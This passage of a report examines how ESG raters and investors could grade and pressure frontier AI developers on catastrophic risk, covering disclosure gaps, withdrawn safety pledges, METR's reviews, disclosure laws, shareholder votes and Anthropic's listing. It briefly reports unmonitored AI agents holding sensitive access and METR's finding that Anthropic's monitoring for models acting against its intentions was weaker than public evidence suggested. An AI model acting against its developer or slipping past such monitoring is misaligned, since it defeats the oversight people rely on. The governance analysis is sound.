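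A bad developer can also benefit from staying silent. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for most of a year it had missed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web covered the lapse in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. FLI had stopped collecting evidence in June, so its summer grades did not reflect these disclosures. If reviewers mark Anthropic down next time, they will be penalising it for disclosing its faults, and a competitor with the same faults could keep its grade by saying nothing.

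Promises are easier to score than conduct, but companies break them. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. It also removed specific danger thresholds from the final version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

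Companies also withdraw promises. SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic applies to a May 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, according to FLI.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's withdrawal of a core safety commitment as necessary for flexibility. The argument for withdrawing it is that a company that stops development alone falls behind and hardly reduces the overall danger. The newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the resulting vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development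 encourages companies to loosen them further. Whoever is right, a score that credited the commitment was out of date once Anthropic withdrew it.

Even a long public report can omit the most important evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public can't see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorer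 who had only the public report would have rated the monitoring too highly.

Some claims are not supported by the evidence cited for them. Anthropic's February 2026 report cited a staff survey as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey was too small to establish much. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

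In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

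Outsiders can check little of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence, a rating firm has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

### Raters with views of their own

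People who know enough to grade AI developers often have strong opinions about them. David Krueger, one of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) seven reviewers, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the grades. One of FLI's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer can therefore lose marks for disagreeing about policy, although a single indicator is unlikely to change its overall grade much.

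SaferAI has a different conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, and then ranked it third of twelve, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 may well have earned the position, since its helpers knew what a strong framework should contain, but an investor would want to discount the score a little.

The sharpest criticism of Anthropic came from people close to the scorecard that ranks it first. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's share offering, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced its support for a public statement, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that CAIS led the effort and that more than 1,000 people have signed. The statement accuses the company of using "safety branding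 to court investors" while it weakens its pledges and races to build AI that can improve itself. The signatories include Krueger and FLI's chair and chief executive, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.

Anthropic can be both the best of the nine companies and unsafe. FLI gave it a D+ for existential safety, and only OpenAI did as well. When a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That claim depends on how strong its competitors' safeguards are as well as its own. Amodei makes a better case by pointing to precautions that cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and blocking many biology requests.

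A catastrophic-risk score should grade developers against absolute standards, as FLI does, rather than relative to their peers. If MSCI graded FLI's results relative to peers, as it does in its own ratings, Anthropic's C+, the best grade, might become a AAA. An investor who saw only the AAA would reasonably conclude that the company had the danger under control.

### Disclosure laws and audits

State laws are starting to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours. Raters should then find fewer frameworks missing. The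 incident reports will help them only if the states or the companies make the details public.

Disclosure won't strengthen developers' promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer that promises little can easily comply. The maximum fine is also less than a millionth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public.

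An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company had done what its framework promised, which neither FLI nor SaferAI can do. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A rater would still need something like SaferAI's score alongside the audit, because a company could comply fully with a weak framework.

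The auditor's independence would matter too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company it examines. Some of METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time. But METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring because the company let it in, and a more distant auditor without that access might have found nothing. A rater should therefore ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor saw and whether the company could remove anything from the findings.

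Comparing developers also requires someone to examine several of them in the same way. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. If these developers agreed to repeat the exercise every year, raters would have comparable evidence about four of the largest before the first Illinois audits begin.

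## How investors can use a rating to press AI companies

An ESG rating affects an AI developer only if investors act on it. They can publish what they expect of companies, talk to managers, vote at annual meetings or attach conditions to new funding. Investors have tried all of these with AI companies, though mostly over privacy, misinformation and human rights.

### Published expectations

Asset owners are pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and similar bodies that invest for their beneficiaries. One of the largest is Norway's sovereign wealth fund, whose manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, published its view on responsible AI in 2023. Its chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance officer, Smith Ihenacho, hold boards accountable for how companies develop and use AI. They expect companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and to manage risks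 to society as well as to the business.

Parts of the fund's view would apply to catastrophic risk, although the view doesn't name it. The fund says that systems that can pose "particularly severe risks" should have additional controls, and that someone independent should verify and regularly audit the company's risk management. It doesn't specify the controls, so almost any developer could claim to have them. A rating with specific criteria would make the expectation easier to enforce. For example, the fund could vote against directors of companies that scored below some minimum on pre-release testing. It has already used its votes on AI in a milder way, by supporting a 2024 proposal that Apple report on its use of the technology.

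New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, said in *NYC Comptroller on corporate stewardship escalation, Israel bonds re-entry* (2026) that he would use the city's $310 billion in pension assets to press US companies on climate, human rights and other issues. He asked the software company Palantir for an independent human rights inquiry. In May he joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, in objecting to SpaceX's planned control structure (NYC Comptroller, 2026). The three investors together had more than $1 trillion, but SpaceX still listed in June with outsized voting power for Musk. Their objection was about shareholders' rights, not AI safety. Levine took up catastrophic risk in October, when Anthropic was preparing to list.

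### Joint engagement

Engagement means the talks, letters and votes through which investors try to change what a company does. In September 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that assesses large companies' effects on society, brought together 32 investors with $6.9 trillion in assets. They asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within a year and a half 19 had done so, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets and a list of 81 companies. It now also asks companies who oversees their AI, how they apply their principles, and how they assess effects on human rights.

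The investors probably can't take credit for all 19. ChatGPT came out two months after the coalition's launch, and many companies would have written AI principles anyway. But some of the companies told the alliance privately that the investors had prompted or hastened their decision.

Companies also tended to make the easier changes. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of companies in the alliance's benchmark with public AI principles rose from 52 to 71, while the number whose principles mentioned human rights rose only from 31 to 38. An ESG rater that gave companies credit just for having a safety framework would probably lead them to publish more frameworks, many of them vague.

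Investors approached 76 companies, of which 52 responded in some way and 31 agreed to a meeting. Of the world's five largest technology companies, only Microsoft actively took part, and the alliance singles out Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta for their poor record.

A public score may work better on such companies. The alliance's benchmark covers 200 companies and lets each one comment on its draft results. Nineteen companies responded to the benchmark but not to the investors, and 17 did the reverse. The benchmark-only group had about twice the average revenue of the other, largely because of a few giant cloud companies. So a developer that ignores investors' letters might still answer a rater that is about to publish its score. Its answer would improve the rater's evidence even if the developer changed nothing else.

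The asset manager Candriam helps lead the coalition, alongside Amundi, Boston Common and Fidelity International. In *Why we can't ignore AI governance*, Chekroun, who leads Candriam's work on the subject, comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the coalition's formal requests do. Chekroun wants boards and executives to have the power to slow or stop deployment when they can't manage the risks, and considers AI a bigger short-term risk to humanity than climate change.

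The coalition is still active, but progress has slowed. Nine companies published new AI policies in 2025, down from 19 in 2024, and 12% of the 200 companies disclose how they govern AI in practice. Chekroun admits that investors have little access to the leading developers and little leverage over them. The coalition is looking for ways to put more pressure on companies that don't respond.

### Shareholder votes

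Shareholders whose talks with a company fail can put a proposal to a vote. Chekroun notes that US proposals on data security, privacy and AI held up in 2025 while social proposals as a whole declined. The table gives one example from 2024 for each of five large technology companies.

| Company | Request | Votes for | Board's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines | 37.5% | Too broad, and could reveal plans to competitors |
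| Microsoft | Report on the risks of using outside data to train AI | about 36% | Existing practices and reports are enough |
| Alphabet | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 17.6% | Existing policies and reports are enough |
| Meta | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 16.7% | Existing policies and reports are enough |
| Amazon | New board committee on AI and human rights | 9.7% | Existing committees already oversee AI |

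All five shareholder proposals failed, and none covered biological weapons, loss of control or who can halt a release. Such proposals are advisory, so a board could ignore one that passed. A rating could help shareholders write a more specific request. For example, they might ask Alphabet to commission an outside audit of Google DeepMind's safety framework, citing the framework's 20% score from SaferAI as the reason.

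The low figure at Meta hides a good deal of outside support. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controlled about 61% of the votes through shares with ten votes each. If we assume that he voted them all against the proposal, support among everyone else was:

outside support = votes for ÷ (all votes cast − founder's votes) = 16.7 ÷ (100 − 61) ≈ 43%

This calculation assumes that every shareholder voted. If holders of a fifth of the outside votes did not vote, Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast would have been about 66%, and about 49% of the outside votes cast would have supported the proposal, despite its heavy defeat overall.

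A founder's votes can also stop shareholders from resubmitting a proposal. US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules let a company leave out a proposal if shareholders recently voted on the same subject and gave it too little support. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. At Meta, a proposal the founder opposes needs at least 64% of the other shareholders' votes to reach 25% of the total.

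The SEC has recently made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals on other grounds. In February 2025 its staff went back to judging a social issue by its importance to the particular company rather than to society. Then, for the season from October 2025 to September 2026, they stopped judging most companies' reasons for excluding proposals, which left shareholders who disagreed with little recourse except to sue. If a developer's rating treated catastrophic risk as financially material, shareholders could use it to argue that the issue matters to that company.

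### Conditions on private money

Venture investors negotiate before they pay, so they can ask for more than public shareholders can. They often get a board seat, regular information about the business and a veto over a few major decisions. They could use the same terms for safety, such as by asking to see a company's unredacted risk report or making part of their payment depend on an outside audit. Asset owners can make such deals too. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, helped lead a funding round for Anthropic before it listed, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*.

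AI companies already accept conditions like these for commercial purposes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached agreed milestones. When the Japanese investment company SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI in 2025, the terms allowed the total to fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its business by the end of the year.

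Few safety conditions in AI deals are publicly known. Perhaps the best-known one came from the sellers, when DeepMind's founders reportedly insisted that Google set up an ethics board as part of its 2014 purchase of the company. Investors may have negotiated others without the public knowing, because private contracts are rarely published.

Anthropic's largest outside shareholders have reasons not to press it. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, and both sell it computing capacity, so Anthropic might buy less from them if it slowed down. Google also competes with Anthropic. Delaying a Claude model could help Google's own models, so a demand from Google for a delay would look self-serving and might interest antitrust regulators.

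Their Class N shares also carry no vote on general matters, and neither do the shares that seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. Suppliers do have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing and unpaid rent, but Zinner cautions that this doesn't mean any have used them to apply pressure.

Investors without votes can still be powerful in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned after four days of pressure from employees and investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that the board had dismissed him over a breakdown of trust, not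 a concern about safety. So investors weren't overruling a safety decision, but a board that wanted to stop a dangerous release could face the same pressure.

Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI now has explicit power to halt a release. The clearest gain in this area therefore came through a public official rather than shareholders.

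### Anthropic's listing

Before Anthropic listed, it planned to give its founders extra votes, partly to protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The seven founders now control a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9%, so a safety proposal could fail even if it won all of their votes.

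The founders have enough votes to elect three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's public mission, and could in principle appoint directors who would stop a dangerous release. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the final say on such a release. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. A rater should therefore give Anthropic only limited credit for the trust, at least until the directors it elects have used their power against the founders' wishes.

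Two investor groups tried to slow Anthropic's listing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked Anthropic to delay it because of safety concerns, as reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. The group also asked Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, two of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On 10 November it published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

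Levine wrote to Amodei in mid-October, asking Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He also raised the loss of control over AI and the misuse of its tools, and warned that a catastrophic safety accident could badly damage the share price, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's report on the letter (2026). The letter is a rare case of a large asset owner citing catastrophic risk as a reason to delay a share sale. In November he repeated his warning and added a complaint about weakened shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's report on the comptroller's warning (2026).

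Anthropic went ahead with its public offering on 19 November. Investors bought about $81 billion of shares, and the price closed the next day at $88.91, above the offer price of $83. Anthropic did announce in October that METR would get staff-level access to assess its models' risks. That news came out on the same day as news of Levine's letter, but the letter probably wasn't the cause, because Amodei had already proposed outside auditors for leading developers in September.

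A bad safety score would have put the most pressure on Anthropic before its share sale, when weaker demand could have reduced the amount it raised. Shareholders who sell now are trading with other investors, so Anthropic keeps the roughly $117 billion it expects to have raised. But it may well need more money to meet its computing commitments. If it sells more shares or bonds, investors could again ask for an audit or better disclosure in return for buying them.

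In Delaware, where Anthropic was incorporated, shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Courts defer heavily to directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a low safety score would not be enough to win such a case, but it might help show that the directors had received a warning.

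### Would shareholders ask for speed or for restraint?

More shareholder power could make AI developers less careful. Investors helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. SoftBank's conditions concerned OpenAI's structure, not its safeguards. Pension funds can also profit from rapid growth. Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* reports that some of the biggest public plans stood to gain from Anthropic's listing.

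Levine and SOC show that some investors want restraint, and a universal owner has a financial reason to want it. But the investors asking for it have very little money in Anthropic. New York City had less than $10 million in the company when Levine wrote his letter, according to Wallstreetcn. At the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation, Amazon's stake was worth about $219 billion, more than 20,000 times as much. If influence depended on the size of each holding, suppliers such as Amazon would have far more than worried pension funds.

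Founder control can therefore help or hurt safety, because it protects cautious founders from impatient shareholders and reckless founders from worried ones. A catastrophic-risk score that penalised founders' outsized voting power, as MSCI did at SpaceX, could count against a founder who was using that power to delay a dangerous model. A rater would do better to look at how founders have used their control and whether anyone can stop them if they misuse it.

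Outside shareholders can't outvote the people in charge at any of the leading US developers. Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, Musk controls SpaceX, and a nonprofit appoints OpenAI's directors. A safety proposal would have a better chance at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder and already talks to the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition. Microsoft's shareholders could also ask it to require an independent safety audit before investing more in OpenAI or Anthropic.
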